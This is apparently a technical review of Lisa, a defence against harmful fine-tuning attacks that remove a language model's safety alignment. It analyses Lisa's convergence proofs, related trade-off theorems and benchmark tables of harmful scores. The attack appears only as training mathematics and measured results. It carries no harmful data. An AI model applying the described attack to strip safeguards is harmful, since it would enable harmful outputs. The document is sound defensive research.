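In the second and third rows, the bound on G_T contains the factor √2·ρ/√(ρ − L), which is smallest at ρ = 2L, where it is about 2.8√L. It rises to 4.9√L at ρ = 1.1L and to 4.7√L at ρ = 10L, so a penalty ten times L gives almost as loose a bound as one barely above L. At ρ = 100L the factor is 14√L. The constant κ, which sets the speed, is proportional to (ρ − L)/ρ², the inverse of the factor's square up to a constant, so it is largest at ρ = 2L.

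This does not make ρ = 2L a recommended setting. The constants c and θ describe the potential, which contains ρ, so they may change with ρ. And no one knows L for these models, so it is unclear whether the default ρ = 1 even satisfies ρ > L.

The bound doesn't show that ρ has to be large or that the proximal term is necessary for good convergence. Huang and colleagues infer both because the bound becomes infinite as ρ approaches L, but an upper bound can go to infinity while the quantity under it stays small. The bound also becomes infinite as ρ grows very large, which they don't consider, so the same reasoning would show that a very large ρ ruins convergence.

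With exact phases, every cluster point satisfies ∇f(w̃*) + ∇h(w*) = 0 for any positive ρ. The potential never rises, so it has a limit D*, and by continuity D(w̃*, w*) = D*. Each w_t minimises D(w̃_t, ·), so in the limit w* minimises D(w̃*, ·). Each w̃_{t+1} minimises D(·, w_t), and the potential at the end of that alignment phase lies between D_t and D_{t+1}, so it also tends to D*. If some u had D(u, w*) < D*, the potential after some alignment phase would be below D*, which is impossible because it never rises and its limit is D*. So w̃* minimises D(·, w*), both gradients of D are zero at (w̃*, w*), and adding them gives the result.

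This argument does not use L. Assuming ρ > L also guarantees that each phase has a unique solution and that the steps shrink, and it gives a convergence rate.

### Phases that stop early

The step allocation K1/K2 does not appear in the theorem. Huang and colleagues write that the two optimality equations hold "without needing any formal assumptions", but they hold only if each phase runs until it reaches its minimum rather than stopping after a set number of steps.

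Suppose the two phases of a cycle stop with leftover gradients e and e′ instead of zero. The sum of the equations becomes

∇f(w̃_{t+1}) + ∇h(w_{t+1}) = ρ(w_t − w_{t+1}) + e + e′.

Even if the weights return to the same point after every cycle, the combined gradient can be as large as the residual gradient left by the phases.

A phase could fall short of the exact solution. Under Lisa's default settings, AdamW can move a weight by only about 0.001 in the 100 steps of an alignment phase. The exact solution for each weight lies at a distance from its starting value equal to the slope of the alignment loss at the solution, divided by ρ. At ρ = 1, the phase therefore cannot reach the solution for any weight whose slope there is above about 0.001. Batches of five examples also make the gradients noisy, even when the true gradient is zero.

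Huang and colleagues introduced the penalty because BSO protects poorly when K1, the number of alignment steps, is small. A theory in which both phases always finish cannot explain this problem or why a penalty should help, because it does not distinguish a 100/900 allocation of steps from a 500/500 one.

The theorem is also limited because it describes what happens as the number of cycles, T, goes to infinity. The standard run on SST-2 has 20 cycles, and the run on GSM8K (50 epochs of 5,000 examples) has 50.

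### Where the weights end up

If each phase is solved exactly and there are many cycles, the limit satisfies ∇f(w̃*) + ∇h(w*) = 0. Huang and colleagues call this a stationary point of the joint problem, but a stationary point of f + h requires both gradients to be evaluated at the same weights, and here they are evaluated at w̃* and w*.

The limit is stationary for the potential D. How far it is from being stationary for f + h depends on the distance between w̃* and w*, which the user phase's equation gives as

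‖w* − w̃*‖ = ‖∇h(w*)‖/ρ.

The provider serves w*. At those weights the joint gradient is

∇f(w*) + ∇h(w*) = ∇f(w*) − ∇f(w̃*),

and by L-smoothness its size is at most L‖w* − w̃*‖, that is,

‖∇f(w*) + ∇h(w*)‖ ≤ (L/ρ)‖∇h(w*)‖.

So a larger ρ brings the limit closer to a true stationary point of f + h. The two sets of weights coincide only at a point where each loss is separately stationary. A model that fits both datasets perfectly might come close to this. If the two losses share no stationary point, a gap between the two sets of weights remains at every finite ρ.

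A similar bound holds partway through training. After t cycles, the joint gradient at w_t is at most

G_t + (L/ρ)‖∇h(w_t)‖.

Once ρ is large, increasing it further weakens the guarantee on the first term but shrinks the second term.

One can also say exactly what w* minimises, or at least what it is stationary for. For ρ > L, let

f_ρ(w) = min over u of f(u) + (ρ/2)‖u − w‖²,

the lowest value that an alignment phase starting from w can reach. Mathematicians call this the Moreau envelope of f. Its gradient at w* is ρ(w* − w̃*), which equals ∇f(w̃*), so w* is a stationary point of f_ρ + h. Since f_ρ is never larger than f, Lisa in effect trades the full user loss against a softened alignment loss. The asymmetry is due only to the provider stopping after a user phase. Stopping after an alignment phase would give w̃*, where the user loss is the softened one.

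### A worked example

The one-weight model used earlier, with f(w) = w²/2, h(w) = (w − 1)²/2 and the joint minimum at 0.5, makes all this concrete. Both losses have curvature 1, so L = 1. Solving the two phases exactly gives

w̃_{t+1} = ρw_t/(1 + ρ),

w_{t+1} = (1 + ρw̃_{t+1})/(1 + ρ).

Substituting the first into the second, one gets

w_{t+1} = 1/(1 + ρ) + (ρ²/(1 + ρ)²) w_t.

This leaves the weight unchanged at w* = (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ), and each cycle multiplies the distance from w* by ρ²/(1 + ρ)². The weight at the end of each alignment phase converges to ρ/(1 + 2ρ), which is as far below 0.5 as w* is above it. At w*, the joint gradient is 2w* − 1 = 1/(1 + 2ρ), which equals the bound (L/ρ)‖∇h(w*)‖, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

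Starting from the aligned model at w = 0:

| ρ | Limit after the user phase | Error remaining after each cycle | Cycles to get 99% of the way | Weight after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 25.0% | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 82.6% | 25 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 98.0% | 232 | 0.165 |

For large ρ, covering 99% of the distance to the limit takes about 2.3ρ cycles. Of these three settings, ρ = 10 is nearest to 0.5 after 20 cycles, although ρ = 100 has a limit closer to 0.5.

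The example also shows that ρ > L is not needed for convergence. At ρ = 1, which equals L, the theorem's bound is infinite, yet the combined gradient falls to a quarter of its value with every cycle. At ρ = 0.1, far below L, each cycle removes more than 99% of the error. But with such a weak penalty, the weight ends up at 0.917, almost the same as training on the user data alone. In this example, raising ρ gives a better compromise between the losses but slows convergence.

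Training also starts slowly at large ρ when the losses are not parabolas. Each exact phase moves the weights a distance equal to the gradient's size at the end of the phase, divided by ρ. If that size never exceeds M, T two-phase cycles can move the model at most 2TM/ρ from its aligned weights. With T fixed at 20, taking ρ to infinity therefore returns the aligned model, as Huang and colleagues remark. In the parabola example, taking T to infinity before ρ gives the joint minimum instead. So a low harmful score after a short run with a strong penalty could mean that the model has reached a good compromise or that it has barely moved.

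### Older results on alternating proximal steps

Lisa's potential is not new. To minimise a sum f + g, Attouch and colleagues replace it with

L_ρ(x, y) = f(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − y‖² + g(y),

which is D under another name, and minimise over x and y in turn. They describe ρ as a penalisation or relaxation parameter, a description that fits Lisa better than the claim that it solves the joint problem itself. Huang and colleagues cite this work for the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property.

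The algorithm differs from Lisa in one respect. Each block gets an additional proximal term, anchored to that same block's previous value. In Lisa's notation, the alignment phase would minimise

f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖² + (1/(2λ))‖w − w̃_t‖²,

and the user phase would likewise have an extra penalty on the distance from w_t, where the last user phase ended. The extra terms guarantee a minimum fall in the potential at every cycle by themselves, so there is no need for ρ > L. The losses don't even have to be smooth. The number λ can be as large as one likes, provided it stays bounded, which makes the extra terms very weak. Under the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, the weights then either go off to infinity or travel a finite total distance and converge to a stationary point of L_ρ, with the same three ranges of θ setting the rate.

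This change would only require a provider to save a second copy of the adapter, and it would remove the condition on ρ that nobody can check for these models. It would not remove the gap between w̃* and w*, since L_ρ is the same function. It also would not deal with phases that stop early, because Attouch and colleagues also assume exact steps and leave inexact ones to future research.

They also treat a special case that helps picture the gap, in which f and g are each zero on their own set and infinite elsewhere. Each proximal step then becomes a projection onto one of the sets, and the algorithm is a variant of von Neumann's alternating projections. If the sets do not meet, a run that starts close enough to a pair of nearest points converges to such a pair, with one point in each set. Alignment data and harmful user data are a bit like two such sets.

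For convex losses, the theory is older still and simpler. Bauschke, Combettes and Reich studied alternating between two proximal steps in *The asymptotic behavior of the composition of two resolvents* (2005). A resolvent is a generalised proximal step, defined for a class of operators that includes the gradients of smooth convex functions. They already looked for a pair of points (x, y). In Lisa's terms, the alignment step takes y to x and the user step takes x back to y. With convex losses, a proximal step never increases the distance between two starting points, whatever the value of ρ, and alternating the two steps converges for every ρ > 0 if such a pair exists. The parabolas are an example. Language-model losses are not convex, so only the weaker non-convex results are available for them.

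### Convergence and safety

The theorem holds for every harmful ratio p, including p = 1, where the user loss h comes entirely from harmful examples. It treats f and h identically, so the proof would still hold if the two datasets were exchanged. At a stationary point of D, the gradients of the two losses cancel, which can happen at a model that answers many harmful requests.

The descent of the potential does imply something about alignment, although Huang and colleagues do not draw it out. Since D never exceeds f(w₀) + h(w₀) after the first alignment phase,

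f(w̃_t) − f(w₀) ≤ h(w₀) − h(w_t) − (ρ/2)‖w̃_t − w_t‖².

If each phase is solved exactly, the alignment loss f at the end of an alignment phase can exceed its starting value by no more than the user loss has fallen. This limits the rise in f, but only loosely. Alignment training leaves f close to zero. If the user loss then falls from 2 to 0.5 per token (a token is a word or part of a word), f can rise to about 1.5, where the model gives the tokens of the safe answers a typical probability of only 22%. The limit also applies to w̃_t, but the provider serves w_t, which comes after another user phase that may have raised f further.

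Even a small alignment loss would show only that the model does well on the provider's own examples. The harmful score depends on answers to requests that are in neither dataset, and no assumption in the theorem connects that score to the alignment loss. In the one-weight example, h could also be the loss on an entirely harmful dataset, with w = 1 as the fully compliant model. At ρ = 10, Lisa would converge to 0.524, the same value as with film reviews.

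## What theory says about trading safety for task accuracy

Lisa's convergence theorem treats the alignment loss f and the user loss h identically, so it gives no estimate of how much task accuracy a provider gives up for safety. Two other papers address that question more directly. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of safety and of capability when fine-tuning either adds a weighted safety loss or keeps the weights near those of the aligned model. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares training on two objectives one after the other with switching between them at random. Lisa has something in common with each of these methods, but neither paper analyses it.

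### A weighted safety loss

In the first strategy, the provider minimises h(w) + λf(w), where λ is the weight on the safety data. Chen and colleagues allow for a provider that no longer has the original safety data and trains on a substitute, so f here is the loss on the substitute. The safety gap is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could reach on it. The capability gap is the same difference for the user data.

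Their first theorem bounds the safety gap:

safety gap ≤ O(1/λ) + O(mismatch in prompts) + O(mismatch in answers),

where O(·) means at most a constant times the quantity in brackets. The 1/λ term comes from a comparison. Let w* minimise h + λf, and let w′ be a model that reproduces the substitute's safe answers perfectly. The combined loss of w* is no higher than that of w′, so

f(w*) − f(w′) ≤ (h(w′) − h(w*))/λ,

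and if no loss can exceed M, the right-hand side is at most M/λ. Chen and colleagues do assume a bound on log-probabilities, but they print it as log P ≤ C, which is true of any probability once C is zero or more. The proof needs log P ≥ −C, so that no answer is too improbable. Such a C has to be large. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one in 10,000 already has a loss of about 921. At λ = 1 the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing in absolute terms, and its value lies in showing how the gap scales.

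The mismatch terms are zero in the Lisa experiments, which reuse the original alignment data. A provider using a substitute dataset would need to account for them, and increasing λ would not reduce them.

The second theorem bounds what the safety data costs in capability:

capability gap ≤ λ Σ P(x) · KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x).

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both datasets, and P(x) is the share of the safety data that has prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the probability distribution of safe answers to a prompt is from the distribution of answers to it in the user data. If 5% of the safety data has prompts that also occur in the user data, and the divergence is 2 for each of those prompts, the bound at λ = 1 is 0.1.

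The proof again compares w* with another model, this time a hybrid that gives the customer's answers on the customer's prompts and safe answers everywhere else. The hybrid has no capability gap, and it falls short on safety only where the two datasets share prompts. The proof requires that a single set of weights can produce this hybrid, but Chen and colleagues assume only that the model can learn each dataset's answers separately, which is a weaker condition. The one-weight model from earlier, with f = w²/2 and h = (w − 1)²/2, cannot produce the hybrid. At λ = 1 its weight settles at 0.5, with a capability gap of 0.125, whether or not the datasets share a prompt. So the theorem's implication that safety data does not reduce capability when no prompts overlap depends on the model having enough capacity to fit both datasets at once.

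That is still good news for a customer who wants to classify film reviews, because film reviews share no prompts with requests for help with crimes. The theorem is harder to interpret when the customer's data is harmful. The capability gap is measured on everything the customer uploaded, including the harmful answers, so part of what the theorem counts as lost capability is the intended effect of the defence. Worse, if the customer's harmful requests differ from the provider's, the hybrid refuses the provider's requests, complies with the customer's, and has no gap on either measure. The theorem does not exclude such a model, which might well fail a safety test on unseen requests.

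Both theorems give upper bounds, and an upper bound that rises with λ does not prove that the cost itself rises. A short argument does show this, in the weak sense that the cost never falls. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are exact minimisers for weights λ₁ < λ₂. Then

h(w₁) + λ₁f(w₁) ≤ h(w₂) + λ₁f(w₂),

h(w₂) + λ₂f(w₂) ≤ h(w₁) + λ₂f(w₁).

Adding the two lines gives f(w₂) ≤ f(w₁), and substituting that into the first gives h(w₁) ≤ h(w₂). So raising the weight never raises the safety loss or lowers the user loss. This requires none of the assumptions above.

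How fast one loss rises as the other falls depends on the task. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write Lisa's objective as α times the safety loss plus 1 − α times the user loss, which omits Lisa's phases and proximal penalty. They varied α in an objective of this form while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task. Code generation worked over a fairly wide range of α, mathematical reasoning worked only over a narrow one, and some tasks' ranges barely overlapped. They report that task performance rises and safety falls as α grows, the opposite of what their formula implies, so α may have weighted the user loss in those runs. Either way, a provider that uses one weight for all its customers will probably get it wrong for some of them.

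### A ball around the aligned model

The second strategy uses no safety data. The provider minimises h(w) while keeping the weights within a distance ε of the aligned weights:

minimise h(w) subject to ‖w − w_align‖ ≤ ε.

This is a hard version of the penalty with a fixed anchor. Chen and colleagues' third theorem bounds the damage to safety:

safety gap of w ≤ safety gap of w_align + L_s ε,

where L_s is the largest change in the safety loss per unit of distance from w_align, anywhere in the ball. The result follows directly from the definition of L_s. Its usefulness depends on a number that nobody has measured for a commercial model, and L_s reflects the most dangerous direction in the ball, which training on a harmless task might never take.

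*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues against relying on a harmless task to avoid this worst case, even though the task's gradients seem to have little to do with safety. Even when the first steps of fine-tuning avoid the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the user loss bends the path towards them. Early in training, the damage grows at least with the fourth power of training time, and at exactly that rate, training twice as long does sixteen times the damage. A limit on distance applies whichever way the path bends.

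The fourth theorem bounds the capability gap. Write g for the gradient of the user loss at the aligned weights and L′ for a cap on that loss's curvature inside the ball. The theorem states that

capability gap of w ≤ capability gap of w_align − ‖g‖²/(2L′).

To prove it, Chen and colleagues consider a single gradient step from the aligned weights, w_align − g/L′, which lowers the user loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′). The best point in the ball must be at least as good as this one, provided this one is in the ball. The step has length ‖g‖/L′, so the argument works only if

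‖g‖/L′ ≤ ε,

and the theorem omits this condition.

Without it the theorem is false. Take h = (w − 1)²/2, with the aligned weight at 0 and ε = 0.1. The gradient has size 1 and the curvature is 1, so the step has length 1, ten times the radius of the ball. The best weight within reach is 0.1, where the capability gap is 0.405. The stated bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For balls too small to hold the full step, one can shorten the step to length ε, and the same proof gives

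capability gap of w ≤ capability gap of w_align − ε‖g‖ + L′ε²/2.

In the example this comes to 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.405, which is exactly right.

The correction matters because the trade-off isn't visible in the published version. There, ε appears only through L′, which can't fall as the ball grows, so enlarging the ball never improves the bound on capability. In the corrected version, a small ball of radius ε allows an improvement of about ε‖g‖ on the task and risks at most εL_s on safety. A tight limit on distance therefore works well when the user loss is steep at the aligned weights and the safety loss is not. When the reverse holds, the provider gives up most of the task improvement to protect against a modest rise in the safety loss.

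### The experiment with Llama-2-7B

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on the base version of Llama-2-7B. They first trained all of its weights on Orca for three epochs. They then fine-tuned it for three more epochs, using LoRA at rank 16, on Alpaca, Open-Platypus (reasoning problems) or CommitPackFT (requests to modify code). Each dataset had 20,000 entries. For the second strategy, they used a penalty λ‖w − w_align‖² in place of the ball constraint, so a larger λ corresponds to a smaller ε.

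The choice of substitute data had the predicted effect. For every positive λ, training on Orca itself gave the smallest safety gap, followed by a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, then the original Alpaca with answers from an older OpenAI model. The two Alpaca versions have the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the answers, and GPT-4 also wrote Orca's answers. With Orca as the safety data, the capability gap was smallest for the code dataset and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap in prompts, but their theorem counts only prompts that are identical in both datasets. The experiment instead varied similarity of subject, which is a looser idea and probably a more useful one.

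In the comparison of the two strategies, the distance penalty kept the safety gap small but left a larger capability gap than the weighted safety loss did. This fits the theory, since the penalty restricts changes in every direction, while the safety data restricts only changes that affect its own answers. The result is weak evidence about safety, however, because Orca is a general instruction set that includes summaries and reasoning problems. The "safety gap" here is the increase in average loss on ordinary instructions, and Chen and colleagues did not send the models harmful requests or count harmful answers. The experiment shows how well the strategies preserve earlier training of any kind. Where Orca also served as the substitute, the model trained with the weighted loss saw the same dataset that was used to measure the gap, which must have helped that strategy.

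Even with real safety data, average loss would be an uncertain guide to safety. *Beyond Average Safety* proves that a limit on the average rise in safety loss still allows large rises on some prompts. If the average may rise by 0.1, the loss can rise by more than 1 on almost 10% of prompts, provided it doesn't change on the rest. Every bound in Chen and colleagues' paper is on this kind of average, and an attacker needs only the prompts on which the model has failed.

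### Training in sequence and at random

Fernando and colleagues consider how to reach a good compromise between two objectives, SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Developers usually finish one before starting the other. Fine-tuning an aligned model on a customer's data has the same structure, with alignment first and the customer's data second.

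They score a model by the weighted sum q·f_DPO + (1 − q)·f_SFT, where q is between 0 and 1, and measure how far it lies above the lowest possible value. Their first theorem states that there are datasets for which sequential training never closes this gap, however long each stage lasts. The proof constructs an example with one weight θ, two prompts and two possible answers. The losses are

f_DPO = log(1 + e^(θ/2 + 5)) and f_SFT = log(1 + e^(−θ/2)).

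The first falls as θ decreases and the second falls as θ increases, so neither has a minimum at any finite θ. With q = 0.5, the best compromise is θ = −5. The DPO stage pushes θ far below that, and the SFT stage then pushes it back up. If the stages are long enough, θ rises past zero, where the gap is at least 0.25.

The theorem covers every q strictly between 0 and 1, but the paper works out only the case q = 0.5. The example extends to the other values because the final θ keeps growing as the stages get longer, and eventually passes any fixed compromise. The theorem shows only what can happen, using an example whose losses conflict by design. If a model can fit two datasets at the same time, training on them in sequence might do little harm.

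The alternative, ALRIGHT, chooses an objective at random before every step, DPO with probability q and SFT with probability 1 − q. Averaged over the coin toss, the expected step is

−η(q∇f_DPO + (1 − q)∇f_SFT),

which is a gradient step on the weighted sum. ALRIGHT is thus ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the compromise, with the random choice of objective as an extra source of noise. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, Fernando and colleagues prove that the expected gap after T steps is at most of order log T/√T. Going from 1,000 steps to 100,000 shrinks that quantity by a factor of about six. (One constant in the detailed bound has the learning rate's scale in the numerator where the proof puts it in the denominator, which does not affect the rate.)

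Both theorems assume that the model scores each answer by multiplying a fixed list of bounded features by trainable weights, then turns the scores into probabilities. Under these conditions, both losses are convex and have bounded gradients, and the convergence proof relies on these properties. A language model fits this description if only its last layer is trainable. LoRA changes the layers below, so the features change during training and the losses are no longer convex. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for such cases.

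### An adaptive schedule, and results on Llama-3-8B

A fixed probability takes no account of how training is going. The variant MAXRIGHT computes two weighted shortfalls on the current batches,

q(f_DPO − f*_DPO) and (1 − q)(f_SFT − f*_SFT),

and takes the next step on whichever objective has the larger one. The starred values are the lowest losses that each objective reaches when trained alone, so the method needs two preliminary runs. Fernando and colleagues give no convergence theorem for it. Computing both losses at every step is also expensive, so they let MAXRIGHT do this only every k steps and reuse old values in between. On the small model Pythia-1B, k = 1 kept training close to the ideal trade-off but ran slowly, while k = 1,000 made the model swing back and forth between the objectives.

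A provider could in principle choose between alignment and user steps in this way, but it would need a separate run on each customer's data to find the lowest user loss, which roughly doubles the work. Harmful examples would also distort the rule. As long as the model has not learned them, the user loss stays above its lowest value, so the rule selects more user steps.

Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B using human preference data for DPO and Alpaca prompts with GPT-4 answers for SFT. The win rate is the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the preference dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. "Mix" minimises the weighted sum directly. The sequential runs divide training between SFT and DPO in the ratios 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3.

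| Method | Win rate, q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | MMLU, q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| Mix | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

All three joint methods beat sequential training on win rate by at least 18 points. On MMLU the differences are small and irregular. ALRIGHT at q = 0.5 and MAXRIGHT at q = 0.25 score below sequential training, although the paper's text describes both new methods as consistently ahead of the baselines. MAXRIGHT has no clear advantage over the simpler ALRIGHT, and neither is reliably better than Mix.

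Their main argument for alternating rather than mixing is that alternating needs less compute. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training, because DPO and SFT need different computations on different kinds of data. This argument does not apply to Lisa, where both losses are SFT losses and a batch can include examples from both datasets. Huang and colleagues found that mixing and BSO took almost the same time per step.

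### Step allocation as a weight

If BSO's phases are short, the share of alignment steps, K1/(K1 + K2), acts as a weight on f, as the probability q does in ALRIGHT. At 100/900, the user loss counts nine times as much as the alignment loss, and running more cycles only brings the model closer to the minimum of that unequally weighted objective. In Chen and colleagues' notation, λ = K1/K2 falls from 1 at 500/500 to 1/9 at 100/900, which multiplies the first term of their safety bound by nine and divides their capability bound by nine.

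Long phases add a second effect, which the one-weight model makes visible. This is an illustration with plain gradient steps and says nothing about the size of the effect in a language model. With f = w²/2, a step on alignment data multiplies w by 1 − η, so an alignment phase multiplies it by a = (1 − η)^K1. With h = (w − 1)²/2, a user phase multiplies the distance from 1 by b = (1 − η)^K2. Training has settled when a whole cycle returns the weight to where it began:

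1 − w = b(1 − aw), so w = (1 − b)/(1 − ab).

If the phases are very short, a ≈ 1 − ηK1 and b ≈ 1 − ηK2, and w comes to K2/(K1 + K2), the minimum of K1·f + K2·h. With a learning rate of 0.001, the results are:

| Allocation (K1/K2) | After the alignment phase | After the user phase | Very short phases, same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/900 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 500/500 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

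The even compromise is 0.5. At 100/900, the model the provider serves is 0.44 away from it. The unequal weights account for 0.40 of that distance, and the length of the phases, together with stopping after a user phase, accounts for the other 0.04. At 500/500, phase length and stopping after a user phase account for the whole distance of 0.12. Shorter phases or a lower learning rate would remove this effect. *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (2015) shows more generally that cycling through convex losses in a fixed order with a constant step size leads to a neighbourhood of their joint minimum, which shrinks with the step size.

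*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) describes something similar in a language model trained with alternating long blocks of SFT and DPO. One of the model's two AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 5.28 to 7.03 in the first DPO block, then fell to 5.06 in the next SFT block.

Researchers in federated learning had already found this weighting effect. In *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) study devices that train for unequal numbers of steps before a server averages their models. They prove that, for parabolas like those above and a small learning rate, the average converges to the minimum of a sum in which each device's loss is weighted by its number of steps. If two devices have minima at 0 and 1 and take 100 and 900 steps, the average again converges to 0.9. They correct for this by dividing each device's update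 by its number of steps before averaging.

The nearest equivalent in BSO would be a learning rate nine times higher in the alignment phase. This restores the balance in the one-weight model, but the weight then swings between 0.29 and 0.71, and the provider serves the model with the weight at 0.71.

### What the penalty does to the weighting

A proximal penalty also changes these weights. Wang and colleagues show that in FedProx, a federated method with such a penalty, a device's weight is proportional to 1 − (1 − ηρ)^K instead of its number of steps K. At η = 0.001, a device with 900 steps counts 6.2 times as much as one with 100 steps if ρ = 1, and 1.6 times as much if ρ = 10, compared with 9 times without the penalty. Under the penalty, adding steps to an already long phase increases its weight very little.

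The same happens in alternation. Adding Lisa's penalty to both phases of the calculation above, with the same 100/900 allocation and learning rate of 0.001, changes the two factors to a = (ρ + r^K1)/(1 + ρ) and b = (ρ + r^K2)/(1 + ρ), where r = 1 − η(1 + ρ). The formula for w does not change.

| ρ | Where the user phase settles | After 20 cycles from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
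| 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In this model, a strong penalty undoes most of the bias that the unequal allocation causes. The user loss and the penalty balance well before the user phase's 900 steps are over, and the remaining steps change nothing. This suggests why a penalty might help when K1 is small, which Lisa's convergence theorem does not explain. At ρ = 100, though, the low weight after 20 cycles again reflects slow training.

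Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, proves that a version of this exchange between speed and accuracy is unavoidable for a broad class of federated updates. The proof covers losses that are parabolas, possibly in many dimensions, with curvatures between μ and L. The condition number χ measures how unevenly an update progresses in different directions, and a high value means slow convergence. For an update whose condition number is at most χ, the smallest worst-case distance from the joint minimum is

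(L − μχ)/(2μL√χ)

per unit of disagreement between the devices' gradients at that minimum. With curvatures between 1 and 10, the distance is 0.45 at χ = 1, 0.15 at χ = 4 and zero at χ = 10. Taking one step per round gives zero bias. Updates with a proximal penalty attain the best possible trade-off but cannot beat it. These results concern averaging in parallel and carry over to Lisa only by analogy, though the analogy is close: raising ρ there also improves the compromise and slows the approach to it.

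AdamW's rescaling makes the step share a less exact guide, because a nearly flat loss can move the model about as far as a steep one. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, devices can be weighted wrongly even if they all take the same number of steps. In an extreme version of the one-weight model, every step moves the weight exactly 0.001 until it reaches the current minimum. BSO at 100/900 then ends its user phases at 1, with no compromise left.

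Counting steps also treats every alignment step as equally valuable, whatever the model has learned before. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula for how the probability of an aligned answer changes during SFT. The formula predicts that a model that has lost its alignment will relearn it from alignment data faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training still affects how the model distributes probability among possible answers. The paper's experiments on safety training and sentiment agree with this. If this also holds within Lisa's cycles, the 100 steps of an alignment phase recover more safety than a weight of 0.1 would suggest.

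## The authors' comparisons across tasks, models and harmful ratios

Theory gives reasons why a proximal penalty might protect alignment when K1 is small, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect. To measure it, Huang and colleagues compared Lisa, at its default settings (100/900 steps, ρ = 1), with SFT, BSO and two published defences, VLGuard and Vaccine. VLGuard mixes safety examples into the user data. Vaccine changes the original alignment and leaves fine-tuning as plain SFT. According to the group's survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), Vaccine solves

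min over w of max over ‖e‖ ≤ r of f_e(w),

where e is a disturbance to the model's internal representation of the text, r is its maximum size, and f_e is the alignment loss under that disturbance. The model learns to answer safely even under the worst such disturbance, in the hope that its alignment will also survive later fine-tuning.

### Results by harmful ratio

The main comparison uses Llama2-7B and 5,000 SST-2 examples, with a harmful share p. All columns but the last give harmful scores.

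| Method | Clean | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | Average | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 95.3 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 46.9 | 94.5 |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 95.3 |
| BSO | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 46.1 | 95.2 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 39.6 | 94.8 |

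Lisa has the lowest harmful score at every ratio above zero, and it costs less than a point of accuracy on average.

The aligned model scored 33.9 before any fine-tuning, so a defence that prevented all of the damage would still score about 34. At p = 0.05, SFT ends 15.2 points above that score and Lisa 2.7 points, so Lisa prevents about 82% of the damage. Lisa's share falls to 64% at p = 0.1 and to roughly half at p = 0.2 and 0.3. VLGuard prevents 47% of the damage at p = 0.05 and 22% at p = 0.3. The averages understate these differences because they include the clean dataset, on which SFT does almost no damage.

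Vaccine has a lower harmful score than SFT on clean data, at 26.6, but 5% of harmful examples erases nearly all of that advantage.

Huang and colleagues also tried entirely harmful data (p = 1), where Lisa scored 44.1 and SFT 52.6, so Lisa prevented a little under half of the damage. SFT did almost no damage in their test on the Alpaca subset described earlier, so that test can't be used to distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

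### Results by dataset size

With p fixed at 0.1, the group varied the number of user examples.

| | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, SFT | 44.7 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| Harmful score, VLGuard | 39.7 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| Harmful score, Lisa | 34.8 | 34.9 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 40.2 |
| Task accuracy, SFT | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
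| Task accuracy, Lisa | 91.3 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |

With 1,000 examples, Lisa's harmful score stays within a point of the floor, but it loses 3.8 points of accuracy. Twenty epochs on 1,000 examples in batches of five come to 4,000 steps, or only four cycles. The model may not have changed much in that time, which would explain both the good harmful score and the worse accuracy.

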